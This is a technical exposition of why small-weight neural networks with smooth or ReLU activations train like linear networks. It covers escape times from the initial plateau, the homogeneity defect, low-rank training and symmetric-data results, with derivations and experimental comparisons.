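The first piece is linear in u and lowers the unit's gain from 1 to about 1 − δ², which slightly larger weights can compensate for. The second piece is uncorrelated with u, and rescaling the weights cannot remove it. Its standard deviation is about 0.82δ³, or 0.82δ² relative to the linear term. At δ = 0.1, the gain is one per cent too low and the second piece is about 0.8 per cent of the linear term.

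If x and −x are equally likely, u² is uncorrelated with u, so the quadratic term of GELU or SiLU adds an even function to the output without changing the gain.

### Why width shrinks the error

Small initial weights guarantee small pre-activations only at the start of training. The weights must grow to fit the data, by an amount that depends on how many hidden units contribute to the output. The following calculation is a rough estimate, not a published theorem.

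Suppose that H balanced, aligned units of equal size in a tanh network with white inputs together represent a linear map of strength s (the length of v). Each unit contributes s/H to that length. Because the units are balanced, |a_j| = ‖w_j‖ = √(s/H), which is also the standard deviation of the pre-activations. The cubic term therefore changes the output by a relative amount of order s/H. For Gaussian inputs, the gain falls by about s/H and the nonlinear remainder is about 0.82 s/H of the linear output.

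At the linear solution for white inputs, s equals the signal strength Γ. With Γ = 1 and 10 hidden units, the pre-activations reach about 0.32 and the gain is roughly 10 per cent too low. With 100 units, the pre-activations reach 0.1 and the gain is one per cent too low. With 10,000 units, the gain is only 0.01 per cent too low. A wide tanh network can therefore implement the entire linear solution while its pre-activations stay in the linear range.

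Units that start from random Gaussian weights end up with different sizes, because aligned units all grow at the same relative rate, which preserves the ratios between their sizes. The linear term grows with the square of a unit's size and the cubic term with the fourth power, so larger units contribute disproportionately to the cubic term. For Gaussian sizes, this triples the error compared with equal-sized units, reducing the gain by about three per cent with 100 units and Γ = 1. The error still scales with s/H.

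The estimated error at the linear solution does not depend on the starting scale ε. Smaller starting weights lengthen the plateau, but only more hidden units or smaller targets reduce the error. The estimate still requires ε to be small enough that the total starting output, of order Hε² or less, is small compared with the target and the initial pre-activations lie in the linear range. With d white inputs, the pre-activations have standard deviation ε√d, so weights of size 0.01 are too large for 10,000 inputs because the pre-activations would start at about 1.

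The estimate also applies only until training reaches the linear solution. If the target has a nonlinear part, the residual is not zero at that solution, and even a small nonlinear term in the training equations can change the weights considerably over a long enough time.

### How even terms cancel

GELU has slope α = 1/2 at zero, so the weights at strength s are √(2s/H). With s = 1 and H = 100, the weights are about 0.14. A single unit with a pre-activation of 0.14 deviates from its linear approximation by 11 per cent. If all output weights were positive, the whole network would also deviate by 11 per cent.

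In a network with random starting weights, about half of the output weights are negative. After alignment, w_j is close to a_j b, where b is the unit vector along β. Each unit's linear contribution is then proportional to a_j², so the linear contributions all add up. Its quadratic contribution is proportional to a_j³, which has the sign of a_j, so the contributions from positive and negative units largely cancel. A sum of H terms with random signs grows only like √H, so this cancellation reduces the relative error from order 1/√H to order 1/H. In the example, the error falls from 11 per cent to about one per cent for units of equal size, and to about four per cent for Gaussian sizes. The cubic contributions of tanh units are proportional to a_j⁴ and do not cancel. The errors of tanh and GELU therefore both shrink like 1/H in a wide network with random signs, although a single GELU unit is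 much less linear than a single tanh unit.

GELU and SiLU in fact satisfy an exact identity at every u:

σ(u) − σ(−u) = u

Two units with weights (a, w) and (−a, −w) together contribute exactly a w·x to the output, however large their weights are. Suppose every unit starts with such a partner, x and −x are equally likely, and the target is an odd function, y(−x) = −y(x). Gradient flow then preserves the pairing, and the network trains exactly like a linear network with α = 1/2, so the higher-order terms of the expansion have no effect. A pair of ReLU units with these weights also contributes exactly a w·x.

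Terms that cancel in the output can still affect the training equations. For q = 2, the correction to dw_j/dt is 2c_2 a_j Rw_j, where R = E[r xxᵀ] is zero when the inputs are symmetric and the residual r is odd. If the target has an even part, R is generally nonzero. For an aligned unit, the correction becomes 2c_2 a_j² Rb, which is the same vector whether a_j is positive or negative. When b·Rb and c_2 are positive, this correction lengthens the input weights that point along b and shortens those that point along −b. The quadratic terms of the two groups then no longer cancel, and the network begins to fit the even part of the target.

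### Low-rank training with smooth activations

If a smooth network trains like a linear one, its weight matrices should change mainly in the few directions that the input-output correlation determines. Xu, Yaras and colleagues (2026) studied this property directly in *Emergent Low-Rank Training Dynamics in MLPs with Smooth Activations*.

Their case study compared six four-layer networks on synthetic data with 32 inputs and four classes. Three used smooth activations (ELU, GELU and SiLU), and three used the ReLU or a leaky variant of it. The ELU returns u for positive u and e^u − 1 for negative u, so its slope is continuous at zero but its curvature jumps. In the ELU network, the middle 24 of the first layer's 32 singular directions turned much more slowly than in the ReLU network, and their singular values stayed closer to their starting values. The GELU and SiLU networks behaved like the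 ELU network, and the leaky variants behaved like the ReLU network. All weight matrices started as orthogonal matrices of scale 1, so the comparison does not test small initialisation.

The theorem concerns a narrower setting. The network has two layers, d whitened inputs, at least d hidden units and K outputs, with K < d/2. Gradient descent on the squared loss trains only the first layer, which starts with orthogonal columns of length ε. The output weights keep their initial values. In matrix notation, with inputs X and targets Y, the first gradient is

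G ≈ −σ′(0) W2ᵀYXᵀ

because all slopes σ′(w_j·x) lie within order ε of σ′(0). The matrix on the right has rank at most K, so all but K of the singular values of the first gradient are of order ε. From this, Xu and colleagues construct a fixed subspace of dimension d − 2K that depends only on the starting weights and the first gradient. They bound the change of the first layer within it at every training step. The bound is small as long as the gradient stays nearly of rank K and its leading directions stay near their starting positions.

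A corollary gives the bound as an explicit function of the step number, but it assumes that the gradient decays steadily and that its trailing singular values remain small. Xu and colleagues support these assumptions with experiments. They also prove, in a simplified setting, that the trailing singular values of a sufficiently wide ReLU network's first gradient do not shrink with ε. In a numerical test at ε = 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1, these values were proportional to ε for GELU and independent of it for ReLU, consistent with only GELU having a linear range.

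They then trained two-layer networks with 64 inputs, 72 hidden units, four outputs and ε = 0.01. For all three smooth activations, nearly all of the change in the first layer occurred in the small block of directions outside the fixed subspace. Training the second layer as well gave almost the same result. This agrees with earlier proofs of low-rank training in deep linear networks, but it does not show that the smooth network computes a linear function, because weights that move in only a few directions can still produce a strongly nonlinear function of the inputs along those directions.

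### What a fixed second layer changes

With one output and constant a_j, the training equations in the linear range reduce to

dw_j/dt = α a_j (β − αΣv)

dv/dt = α (a_1² + … + a_H²)(β − αΣv)

When the second layer is fixed, the input weights grow at a constant rate at first rather than exponentially, because the feedback between layers that causes the long plateau is gone. If the output weights are of order one, the origin is not a saddle for the trainable weights, and the time needed to fit the data hardly depends on ε. The function v follows plain linear regression at a constant multiple of its usual speed. The output is also linear in the trainable weights, so the linear network and the linearised network are the same, even though the weights may grow to many times their starting size.

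Pre-activations can also be smaller when the output weights are fixed at order one. To produce an output of strength s, H units with such weights need pre-activations of order s/H, compared with √(s/H) when both layers are trained and balanced. Results for a fixed second layer therefore cover an easier case than training both layers from small weights.

### The conjecture that the network stays linear

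In their experiments, Xu and colleagues found that the trailing singular values of the gradient stayed very small throughout training, which the theorem for the first step does not explain. In the version of February 2026, they conjectured that the cause was approximate linearity at every step t:

W2σ(W1(t)X) ≈ σ′(0) W2W1(t)X

A revised version of the paper keeps the measurements but drops the conjecture and makes the small singular values an assumption of the corollary. Nobody appears to have proved the conjecture since. The evidence for it is indirect, because a linear network has a gradient of rank at most K, but a nonlinear network can also have a low-rank gradient.

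The sizes in the experiment still make the conjecture plausible until the network reaches the linear solution. The 72 output weights were drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, so for each output their squares add up to about 24. Gradient descent from nearly zero input weights tends to make small changes, and the smallest pre-activations that produce an output of 1 are about a_j/(24α). Their typical size is 0.02 for the ELU and 0.05 for GELU and SiLU. At 0.05, GELU deviates from its straight line by four per cent, and part of this error cancels in the output because the output weights have mixed signs. By the same calculation, with far fewer hidden units or much larger targets, the pre-activations would leave the linear range before the network reached the linear solution.

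*The Surprising Simplicity of the Early-Time Learning Dynamics of Neural Networks* (2020) proves a related result. When only the first layer is trained, the network's outputs on the training data stay close to those of a linear model early in training, with high probability over the data. The theorem covers piecewise linear activations as well as smooth ones, so small pre-activations cannot fully explain the result. The theorem applies only to early training, whereas the conjecture covers all of training.

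## How long the first linear phase lasts

A network with a smooth activation behaves like a linear network at least until its small weights have grown from the starting scale ε to a fixed small size ϑ. The time this takes is called the escape time. For a two-layer network whose layers both start small, the escape time is of order (1/Γ) log(1/ε), as in a linear network. Rawal and DeWeese prove this as one case of a law for networks of any depth. In this law, the escape time depends on how many layers start small, and the total number of layers affects only the constant factor.

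### The law and its assumptions

The network has L layers of weights and a single output:

f(x) = W_L σ(W_{L−1} σ(… σ(W_1x)))

The first r layers start at scale ε and the remaining L − r layers at order one. The activation is smooth, with σ(0) = 0 and a positive slope α at zero. Training is gradient flow on the squared loss, and the signal strength Γ = ‖E[yx]‖ is positive. The starting weights must also not be exceptionally badly aligned with the signal, which is unlikely for random weights. As ε goes to zero, the escape time then has the following order:

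| Layers that start small | Escape time |
|---|---|
| r = 1 | 1/Γ |
| r = 2 | (1/Γ) log(1/ε) |
| r ≥ 3 | (1/Γ) ε^(−(r−2)) |

"Order" here means that the escape time divided by the expression in the table stays between two positive constants that do not depend on ε. A ten-layer network with two small layers has a plateau of logarithmic length, like a two-layer network. If all layers start small, r equals L and the exponent matches the one Jacot and colleagues found for deep linear networks.

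### The homogeneity defect

A nonlinear activation makes the balance law only approximate. The proof has to show that the error stays small at any depth.

Let z_l be the vector of pre-activations in layer l, and let ℓ be the loss on one example. Under gradient flow, the sum of the squared weights in layer l changes at the rate

d‖W_l‖²/dt = −2 E[z_l · ∂ℓ/∂z_l]

The same equation holds for layer l + 1, with z_{l+1} in place of z_l. Both rates depend on the hidden units between the two layers, but in different ways. By the chain rule, the derivative ∂ℓ/∂z_l contains the slope σ′(z_l), so the rate for layer l contains the product zσ′(z) for each unit. Layer l + 1 receives the units' outputs, so its rate contains σ(z) instead. Subtracting the two rates gives

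d(‖W_{l+1}‖² − ‖W_l‖²)/dt = 2 E[δ_l · φ(z_l)], with φ(z) = zσ′(z) − σ(z)

where δ_l is the derivative of ℓ with respect to the units' outputs. This equation is exact and generalises the two-layer one given earlier. A matrix version describes how W_{l+1}ᵀW_{l+1} − W_lW_lᵀ changes.

The function φ, the homogeneity defect, is zero for homogeneous activations such as the identity and the ReLU, for which multiplying the input by a positive number multiplies the output by the same number. Du, Hu and Lee proved in *Algorithmic Regularization in Learning Deep Homogeneous Models* (2018) that, for these activations, gradient flow exactly preserves the difference between the squared lengths of each hidden unit's incoming and outgoing weights.

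For a smooth nonlinear activation, the defect starts at the first nonlinear order:

φ(z) = (q − 1) c_q z^q + higher terms

At a pre-activation of 0.1, the defect of tanh is only 0.7 per cent of the pre-activation. But the logistic sigmoid has a defect of −½ at zero, so small weights do not preserve its balance law.

Little imbalance accumulates between the weights of a network with one Gaussian input g of unit variance, one tanh unit and the target y = Γg. When both weights, a and w, have size X, the difference a² − w² grows at a rate of about 4ΓX⁴, while a² and w² each grow at about 2ΓX². By the time X reaches ϑ, the difference is about ϑ⁴. For ϑ = 0.1, the squared weights are each about 0.01 and differ by about one per cent. Nearly all of this difference arises near the end, because its growth rate increases with the fourth power of X.

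### Why every layer's gradient is nearly rank one

The target may be strongly nonlinear, and yet the network initially responds only to its linear part. To show this, the proof splits the target into two pieces:

y = w⋆·x + y⊥, with w⋆ = Σ⁻¹β

The first piece is the linear solution. The second is the nonlinear residual, which is uncorrelated with every input: E[y⊥x] = 0.

Each layer's gradient is an average of the residual y − f(x) multiplied by the derivative of f with respect to that layer's weights. While pre-activations are small, this derivative is almost linear in x, so y⊥ contributes almost nothing to the average. The output f(x) is also small compared with the target. To leading order, layer l therefore changes at the rate

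dW_l/dt ≈ α^(L−1) (W_L … W_{l+1})ᵀ (W_{l−1} … W_1β)ᵀ

The right-hand side is a column vector times a row vector, so it has rank one. The column gives the output's sensitivity to each unit in layer l, and the row is the signal β after passing through the earlier layers. With two layers, the formula reduces to the early growth equations of a linear network.

For the first layer, the row vector is always βᵀ, so at any time W_1 is its starting value plus a matrix whose rows all lie along β, plus a small error. The starting value stays at size ε while the second term grows, so the network's function turns towards β. At escape, the sine of the remaining angle is at most of order ε/ϑ plus the error level discussed below. *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* describes a similar result from earlier work on activations that are differentiable at zero, such as the arctangent. When all layers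 start small, every weight matrix has rank one in the first escape direction.

### Two sources of error

Up to constants, the relative error of the rank-one formula is at most

m₀^(q−1) ν₀² + m₀^r/Γ

Here m₀ is the size that the small layers may reach before the argument stops applying.

The first term comes from the curvature of the activation. The factor m₀^(q−1) is the relative error of approximating the activation by a straight line at pre-activations of order m₀. The factor ν₀² bounds the ratio of the total variation reaching a layer to the part that correlates with the linear solution. Variation in other directions moves the pre-activations away from zero without adding to the signal, so a large ν₀ makes the linear approximation worse.

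The second term comes from the network's own output, which reduces the residual that drives learning. With r small layers, the output is of order m₀^r. This reduction matters once the output is no longer small relative to Γ, so when the signal is weak, the weights can grow less before the error becomes noticeable.

For d white inputs, ν₀² is at least d. With 100 inputs, a tanh network and m₀ = 0.1, the first term is therefore at least 1, so the bound guarantees nothing. With m₀ = 0.01, the first term can be as small as 0.01. For GELU or SiLU, m₀ must be about 10⁻⁴ to reach the same error level. The theorem establishes linear behaviour only while the weights are very small, but the estimates for wide networks in the previous section suggest that it can last until the network reaches the linear solution.

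### Closing the feedback loop

Let v be the linear function that the weights represent, so that v = α^(L−1)(W_L … W_1)ᵀ. Its overlap with the signal is the number v·β. Multiplying the rank-one formula by W_l and adding up the entries gives

d‖W_l‖²/dt ≈ 2 v·β

for every layer. All layers gain squared size at the same rate, as the balance law requires, and this rate is set by the overlap.

The overlap in turn depends on the weights. If the small layers all amplify the signal by a similar factor X, passing through r of them multiplies it by X^r. The overlap is then a constant times ΓX^r, and so

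d(X²)/dt ≈ constant × ΓX^r

Larger weights produce a larger overlap, which makes the weights grow faster. The equation contains only X, so it determines the escape time.

The hard part of the proof is showing that the layers stay aligned. If the output of one layer fell mostly in directions that the next layer ignores, the overlap could be much smaller than ΓX^r. Rawal and DeWeese rule this out with a bootstrap argument. They assume bounds on alignment and on the relative sizes of the layers, with some constant K. While these bounds hold, the training equations imply the same bounds with a constant smaller than K/2. The bounded quantities change continuously, so they cannot reach K without first exceeding K/2. The assumed bounds therefore hold until the small layers reach size m₀.

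This gives an upper limit on the escape time. The lower limit holds because no small layer can change faster than a constant times ΓM^(r−1), where M is the size of the largest small layer. Both limits depend on ε and Γ in the same way.

### Solving the equation for one number per layer

The law is easiest to derive when all units in a layer are identical and each layer has a single size X_l. For Gaussian inputs and a target with one feature, gradient flow preserves this symmetry among units. With suitable learning rates for the layers, the sizes obey

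dX_l/dt ≈ K × (the product of all the other sizes)

where K is proportional to α^(L−1)Γ. Suppose that r sizes start at ε and the rest at order one. The small ones remain equal to a common value X. If the large ones barely change, they can be absorbed into a new constant K′, which leaves

dX/dt = K′X^(r−1)

The time that X needs to grow from ε to ϑ is

- (ϑ − ε)/K′ for r = 1,
- (1/K′) ln(ϑ/ε) for r = 2,
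- (ε^(−(r−2)) − ϑ^(−(r−2))) / ((r − 2)K′) for r ≥ 3.

With K′ = 1 and ϑ = 0.1, these formulas give the following times:

| | ε = 10⁻² | ε = 10⁻³ | ε = 10⁻⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| r = 1 | 0.09 | 0.099 | 0.1 |
| r = 2 | 2.3 | 4.6 | 6.9 |
| r = 3 | 90 | 990 | 9,990 |
| r = 4 | 4,950 | 500,000 | 50 million |

A single small layer grows at a constant speed, because all the layers that drive its growth are already large. Two small layers drive each other's growth and grow exponentially. With three or more, growth is extremely slow at first and then accelerates sharply. When three layers start at a small size ε, their weights take about half of the escape time to double to 2ε. Jacot and colleagues found the same growth patterns in linear networks whose layers all start small. Along the fastest escape paths, the weights grow exponentially with two layers, and in proportion to (T − t)^(−1/(L−2)) with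 L > 2 layers, where T is a finite time.

The assumption that the large layers barely change is consistent with the equations. A large layer of size s obeys dX_l/dX = X/s, so it changes by about ϑ²/(2s) before escape, or 0.005 for s = 1 and ϑ = 0.1. Rawal and DeWeese prove that the large weight matrices of the full network also change by order ϑ². The small layers change by order ϑ, which is their entire size at escape.

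K depends on the activation through the factor α^(L−1). GELU has slope α = ½, so in a four-layer network the escape takes about eight times as long as with an activation of slope 1 on the same data. The order q of the first nonlinear term affects only smaller corrections.

### A two-layer example

Take again one Gaussian input of unit variance and one tanh unit, with target y = 0.5g and starting weights a = w = 10⁻⁴. Here Γ = 0.5, α = 1 and r = 2. For ϑ = 0.1, the formula gives

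τ ≈ (1/0.5) ln(0.1/0.0001) = 2 × 6.91 = 13.82

With a gradient descent step of 0.01, this corresponds to about 1,380 steps. Starting at 10⁻⁸ instead would raise the escape time to 32.2.

The two sources of error can be computed explicitly in this case. Keeping the next terms in the training equations gives, for the average size X of the two weights,

dX/dt ≈ ΓX (1 − 2X² − X²/Γ)

The term 2X² comes from the curvature of tanh, and X²/Γ from the network's own output. Integrating from ε to ϑ gives

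τ ≈ (1/Γ) [ln(ϑ/ε) + ϑ² + ϑ²/(2Γ)]

Each correction adds 0.02 to the escape time, bringing it to 13.86. A linear network has only the second correction, so the curvature of tanh delays escape by 0.02, or about 0.15 per cent. The 0.02 delay does not depend on ε, because almost all of it arises just before escape.

Escape also comes before most of the learning. At X = 0.1, the network represents a slope of about X² = 0.01, compared with 0.5 at the linear solution, and the loss has fallen by only four per cent. On the linear network's learning curve, the slope reaches half of its final value at about time 17.7. The theorem therefore covers the plateau and only the start of the drop in loss.

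### Features can cancel in the signal strength

The law summarises the data by one number, Γ. This is the length of a vector, and several features of a target can contribute to that vector. Suppose that

y = μ_1 σ(g_1) + μ_2 σ(g_2) + …

where g_k is the projection v_k·x divided by its standard deviation s_k. For Gaussian inputs,

E[yx] = h (μ_1 Σv_1/s_1 + μ_2 Σv_2/s_2 + …), with h = E[gσ(g)] for a standard Gaussian g

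The signal is therefore a sum of vectors, one for each feature. Γ is the length of the sum, and it can be much smaller than the lengths of the individual vectors.

For GELU features, h = ½. With white inputs and two GELU features of amplitude 1 whose directions have unit length, Γ = 1 if the directions coincide. Γ falls to 0.71 when they are 90 degrees apart and to 0.087 at 170 degrees, where the escape is 11.5 times slower than when they coincide. If the directions are opposite, the two vectors cancel, so Γ = 0 and the law does not apply, even though the target GELU(u) + GELU(−u) is not zero.

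Input covariance changes both the lengths and the directions of the arrows. If two uncorrelated inputs have variances 1 and 4, a feature along the second input contributes an arrow twice as long as an equally strong feature along the first. In principle, Γ can be computed before training, without knowing the features, by averaging yx over the data set.

The vector sum β also determines what the network learns during escape. The network's linear function grows along β, so its correlations with all the features grow in fixed proportions. For white inputs and features of unit length, the correlation with feature k is proportional to β·v_k. If two features are 60 degrees apart and have amplitudes 1 and −0.3, these correlations are in the ratio 0.85 to 0.2. The network's output therefore initially correlates positively with the second feature, even though the target subtracts it.

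Rawal and DeWeese tested these proportions on targets with three features. They measured the growth of the first correlation and used the predicted ratios to compute the other two, without fitting anything to either. The predictions stayed close to the measurements, including for targets whose features partly cancelled. The analysis shows that, for a single output, the linear parts of all the features leave the first saddle together, so any separate learning of individual features must happen afterwards. An earlier version of the paper had described the features as escaping one after another.

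### How much loss one direction can remove

A short escape time does not imply a large fall in the loss. During the first escape, the network's output is close to c b·x, where b is the unit vector along β and c is a growing number. Compared with a zero output, this lowers the loss by

cΓ − ½c² bᵀΣb

The reduction is largest at c = Γ/(bᵀΣb), where it equals

Γ² / (2 bᵀΣb)

The loss can fall by at most this much while the network uses only the direction b. For white inputs this limit is ½Γ², the full improvement from the linear solution. For correlated inputs it is usually lower. In the earlier example with input variances 1 and 4 and the target x₁ + x₂, the escape direction can remove at most 2.22 of the initial loss of 2.5. The weights must turn towards the linear solution to remove the remaining 11 per cent.

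If the target has a large nonlinear part, most of the loss remains even with the best linear function, so a network can leave its first plateau at the predicted time and still have learned very little of the target. For white Gaussian inputs and the target y = 0.5x₁ + x₂x₃, the signal strength is 0.5, as in the two-layer example, so the plateau has the same length to leading order. But no linear function can remove more than 20 per cent of the loss. For the target tanh(v·x), with v of unit length, a linear function can remove 93 per cent.

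### Experimental tests

The theorem does not give the constant factor in the escape time. In each main experiment, Rawal and DeWeese set this constant from one calibration point and compared the other measurements with the law. In tanh networks with one to six small layers, over 12 random initialisations, the measured times followed the predicted dependence on ε.

In another experiment, they rotated the features of the target, which changes how much the features' contributions cancel. They also compared Γ with four other measures of signal strength. For each measure, they fitted the constant to 17 of the 18 data points, used the fit to predict the remaining one, and repeated this so that each point was left out once.

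| Measure of signal strength | Typical error of the predicted escape time |
|---|---|
| Γ, the length of the vector sum | 0.8% |
| Standard deviation of the linear solution's output | 9.9% |
| Square root of the summed squared arrow lengths | 38% |
| Length of the longest arrow | 38% |
| Sum of the arrow lengths | 49% |

The last three measures ignore the angles between features, and their large errors are strong evidence that cancellation affects the escape time.

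Rawal and DeWeese also tested the law on non-Gaussian inputs, using images from MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs). Γ and one calibration point again predicted the escape times. The predictions also held for other thresholds ϑ, and when the training loss alone defined the moment of escape. They still held when gradient flow was replaced by gradient descent with finite steps, or by stochastic gradient descent, which estimates each step from a small random batch of examples. The theorem covers neither of these training methods, so the evidence for them is purely empirical.

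To compare activations, they trained tanh, GELU and SiLU networks with four small layers, for which the escape time should equal a constant times (ε⁻² − ϑ⁻²). The measured constant varied by at most 1.2 per cent for ε between 0.12ϑ and 0.27ϑ, but at ε = 0.6ϑ it was about 10 per cent too high for all three activations. Since tanh has q = 3 and the others have q = 2, the similar deviations suggest that curvature is not the main cause. They may arise instead because weights that start so close to the threshold have little time to align.

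The earlier version of the paper reports a less exact match for eight-layer tanh networks trained with stochastic gradient descent. The predicted exponents of ε for r = 3, 5 and 8 were −1, −3 and −6, and the fitted ones were −1.22, −2.74 and −5.42. These differences exceed the fits' statistical errors of 0.06 to 0.14. Larger r required larger starting weights, up to half the usual scale, because networks with smaller weights would have taken too many steps to escape. The law describes the limit of small ε, so some deviation is unsurprising. A network also counted as having escaped only when its loss fell from about 0.19 to below 0.02. The best linear fit to this target leaves a loss of about 0.014, so the measured times include most of the linear learning as well as the plateau.

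### What happens after escape

The theorem covers only the first escape. The same analysis cannot be repeated from that point, because the layers that started small now have size ϑ along the signal direction. Their weights in other directions may still be much smaller, and the nonlinear residual y⊥, which hardly affected the gradient during the plateau, can later make these weights grow. Rawal and DeWeese leave open whether this produces further plateaus, and whether their length would again depend on the number of small layers.

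They also leave open the case of several outputs. The signal is then a matrix with several modes, so the escape law may have to be combined with the mode-by-mode learning of linear networks. They do not compute the constants in the law either, so for a new architecture the theorem predicts how the plateau's length changes with ε and Γ, but finding the length itself requires at least one training run.

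## When ReLU networks behave like linear networks

The escape law does not cover the ReLU, which is not linear around zero, however small the weights are. Chen and colleagues point out that a smooth activation such as SiLU also stops being nearly linear when the weights are very large. It then acts like a leaky ReLU, which returns u for positive u and κu for negative u, with κ between 0 and 1. Some two-layer ReLU networks nevertheless follow a linear network throughout training. Whether this happens depends mainly on the data.

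### A straight line plus an absolute value

The ReLU and its leaky variants can be written as

σ(u) = mu + (1 − m)|u|, with m = (1 + κ)/2

Here m is the average of the slopes on the two sides of zero. It is 1/2 for the ReLU and 1 for the identity. Inserting this into the network gives

f(x) = m v·x + (1 − m) (a_1|w_1·x| + … + a_H|w_H·x|)

The first term is linear, and the second is even, meaning that it has the same value at x and −x. Zhang and colleagues use this split in *When Are Bias-Free ReLU Networks Effectively Linear Networks?* to prove that the only odd functions a two-layer bias-free (leaky) ReLU network can represent are linear ones. An odd function has no even part, so the second term must be zero, which leaves only m v·x. Basri and colleagues had given a longer proof in 2019 for inputs spread uniformly over a sphere, whereas the newer proof places no condition on the inputs.

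The restriction also determines the best possible fit. Suppose that x and −x are equally likely and that the target is odd, and write g(x) for the even part of the network. The loss then splits into

L = ½ E[(y − m v·x)²] + ½ E[g(x)²]

because the product of an odd and an even function averages to zero. The even part can only add to the loss. For a target such as the cube of one input, a million hidden units therefore cannot beat the least-squares linear fit.

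A third layer removes this limit. Zhang and colleagues give the example σ(σ(x₁) − σ(x₂)) − σ(σ(−x₁) − σ(−x₂)), which is odd but not linear. But without biases, doubling the input still doubles the output at any depth, so the network cannot give opposite labels to two points on the same ray from the origin.

### Symmetric data

A network that can only end at a linear function could still compute nonlinear functions during training. Zhang and colleagues show that its function is also linear during training if the input distribution is even and the target is odd. In a finite data set, this means that every example (x, y) has a matching example (−x, −y). In the limit of infinite data, zero-mean Gaussian inputs with an odd target satisfy both conditions.

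A ReLU unit is active only where w_j·x is positive, which is one side of a plane through the origin. The plane separates x from −x, so one example of each mirrored pair is on the active side (apart from points on the plane itself). Both examples have the same product yx. The average of yx over the active side is therefore β, whatever the direction of w_j. The active side holds half of the data, so the unit's gradient contains β/2. In a leaky ReLU unit, the other half adds κβ/2, for a total of mβ.

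While the output is negligible, the weights thus obey

da_j/dt = m w_j·β

dw_j/dt = m a_j β

These are the early growth equations of a linear network, slowed by the factor m. Every unit turns towards the line through β, as it would without an activation function.

Later the residual also contains the network's own output. Its linear part is odd and leaves the argument intact, but an even part would break the symmetry. After alignment w_j = a_j b, where b is the unit vector along β, and the even part becomes

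(1 − m) |b·x| (a_1|a_1| + … + a_H|a_H|)

This is zero if the squares of the positive output weights have the same sum as the squares of the negative ones. Zhang and colleagues assume this equality at the start, together with exact alignment (along b or any other common direction). All aligned units grow at the same relative rate, so both properties last. The full training equations are then

da_j/dt = m w_j·(β − mΣv)

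dw_j/dt = m a_j (β − mΣv)

The equations here are exact for weights of any size, whereas a smooth activation with slope m at zero gives them only approximately, and only when pre-activations are small.

The rescaling of weights and time used for smooth activations therefore turns the network into an ordinary linear one. By the theorem, if the starting weights of the two networks differ by the right factor, the (leaky) ReLU network at time t computes the same function as the linear network at time (κ + 1)t/2, and its weights are √(2/(κ + 1)) times as large. With κ = 0.5, it trains three quarters as fast as the linear network, with weights 1.15 times as large. With κ = 0, the ordinary ReLU, it trains half as fast, with weights 1.41 times as large. The theorem covers the squared loss and the logistic loss, a standard loss for classification, with or without a penalty on the squared weights.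 For white inputs, linear networks have an explicit formula for the whole course of training, so the theorem also gives one for (leaky) ReLU networks.

### How well random weights satisfy the assumptions

Random starting weights are neither aligned nor exactly balanced in sign. Zhang and colleagues prove that small random weights become aligned early in training, with an absolute error of the order of their starting size, but the proof covers only times up to ln(1/w)/(Γ + Tr Σ), where w is the overall size of the starting weights and Tr Σ is the total variance of the inputs. For a ReLU network with Γ = 1 and two white inputs, alignment to within 10 per cent by that time would require w to be about 10⁻⁶, ignoring constants. With 100 white inputs, it would require about 10⁻²⁰².

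The approximation was far more accurate in experiments than the guarantee implies. Zhang and colleagues trained networks from small Gaussian weights that violated the assumptions. After rescaling, the weights of the (leaky) ReLU networks differed from those of the linear network by less than 0.3 per cent. The loss curves for different values of κ also coincided when plotted against rescaled time.

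A short calculation suggests why unequal signs do little harm. Take white Gaussian inputs and aligned ReLU units, and let u₊ and u₋ be the sums of the squared positive and negative output weights. The network then has slope u₊ along b where b·x is positive and slope u₋ where it is negative. Each group of units is active on only one side, and the training equations give

du₊/dt = u₊(Γ − u₊)

du₋/dt = u₋(Γ − u₋)

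These are two separate sigmoids, each rising half as fast as the linear network's. Both slopes end at Γ, so the final function is linear even if the groups start unequal. Before then, the group with the smaller initial sum lags the other by (1/Γ) ln(u₊/u₋), calculated from the initial sums with the larger in the numerator. With Gaussian weights, this lag is typically about 0.35/Γ for 100 units and a tenth of that for 10,000. By comparison, a slope takes 4.4/Γ to rise from 10 to 90 per cent of its final value.

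### Linear end points and earlier results

Under the theorem's conditions, the ReLU network also converges to the same solution as the linear network. With the squared loss, this is the linear solution Σ⁻¹β. With the logistic loss, if a plane can separate the two classes, it is the max-margin classifier, the separating plane whose distance to the nearest data point is largest.

Kaifeng Lyu and colleagues proved in 2021 that two-layer leaky ReLU networks trained on separable data converge to the linear max-margin classifier if the mirror image (−x, −y) of every example is added to the data. Zhang and colleagues observe that adding these mirror images creates exactly the symmetry that makes the network linear, so the result follows from what was already known about linear networks. For the same reason, if no plane separates the classes, adding mirror images can prevent a network from learning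 a task that it might have learned from the original data.

Sarussi and colleagues (2021) found that leaky ReLU networks reach a nearly linear decision boundary when a linear rule generates the labels, although their theory assumes a fixed second layer. Researchers had also observed that ReLU networks learn linear targets from Gaussian inputs about half as fast as linear networks do, and this difference in speed now has an exact explanation.

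Real data sets are never exactly symmetric. To test a small violation, Zhang and colleagues moved one of six data points a distance δ from its symmetric position. The ReLU network at first closely followed the linear network's loss curve and reached a nearly linear solution. It stayed there for a time roughly proportional to 1/δ, so longer when the data were closer to symmetric, and then moved on to a nonlinear solution.

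The theorem does not extend to deep bias-free ReLU networks, because they can learn odd nonlinear functions. But if the target is linear and the inputs are symmetric, their weights resemble those of a deep linear network. In simulations, the first and last layers had the same rank-one form as in the linear network. The middle layers had the same positive entries as the linear network's but zeros in place of the negative ones, which gives them rank two. Zhang and colleagues prove that a network in this form (with equally strong positive and negative parts) stays in it and trains like a deep linear network. It is still a conjecture that small random initial weights lead to this form.

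### Early alignment on other data

Without symmetry, the average of yx over a unit's active side depends on where that side is, so hidden units with different starting directions receive different gradients. The function that organises their movement is

G(u) = E[y σ(u·x)] = m β·u + (1 − m) E[y |u·x|]

It measures how strongly the output of a hidden unit with input weights u correlates with the target. On symmetric data the second term is zero, and over all directions G has one peak at b and one lowest point at −b. On other data the second term can move the peak or create others.

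Maennel, Bousquet and Gelly (2018), in *Gradient Descent Quantizes ReLU Network Features*, introduced this description for ReLU networks with very small starting weights. Let D(w) be the gradient of G at w, which is the average of yx with the inactive inputs weighted by κ. While the network's output is negligible, each unit evolves on its own:

da_j/dt = w_j·D(w_j)

dw_j/dt = a_j D(w_j)

The ratio q_j = w_j/a_j then satisfies

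dq_j/dt = D(w_j) − (q_j·D(w_j)) q_j

This equation does not contain the size of the weights, so the time a typical unit takes to turn does not depend on ε. The directions therefore settle before the loss changes, as in silent alignment.

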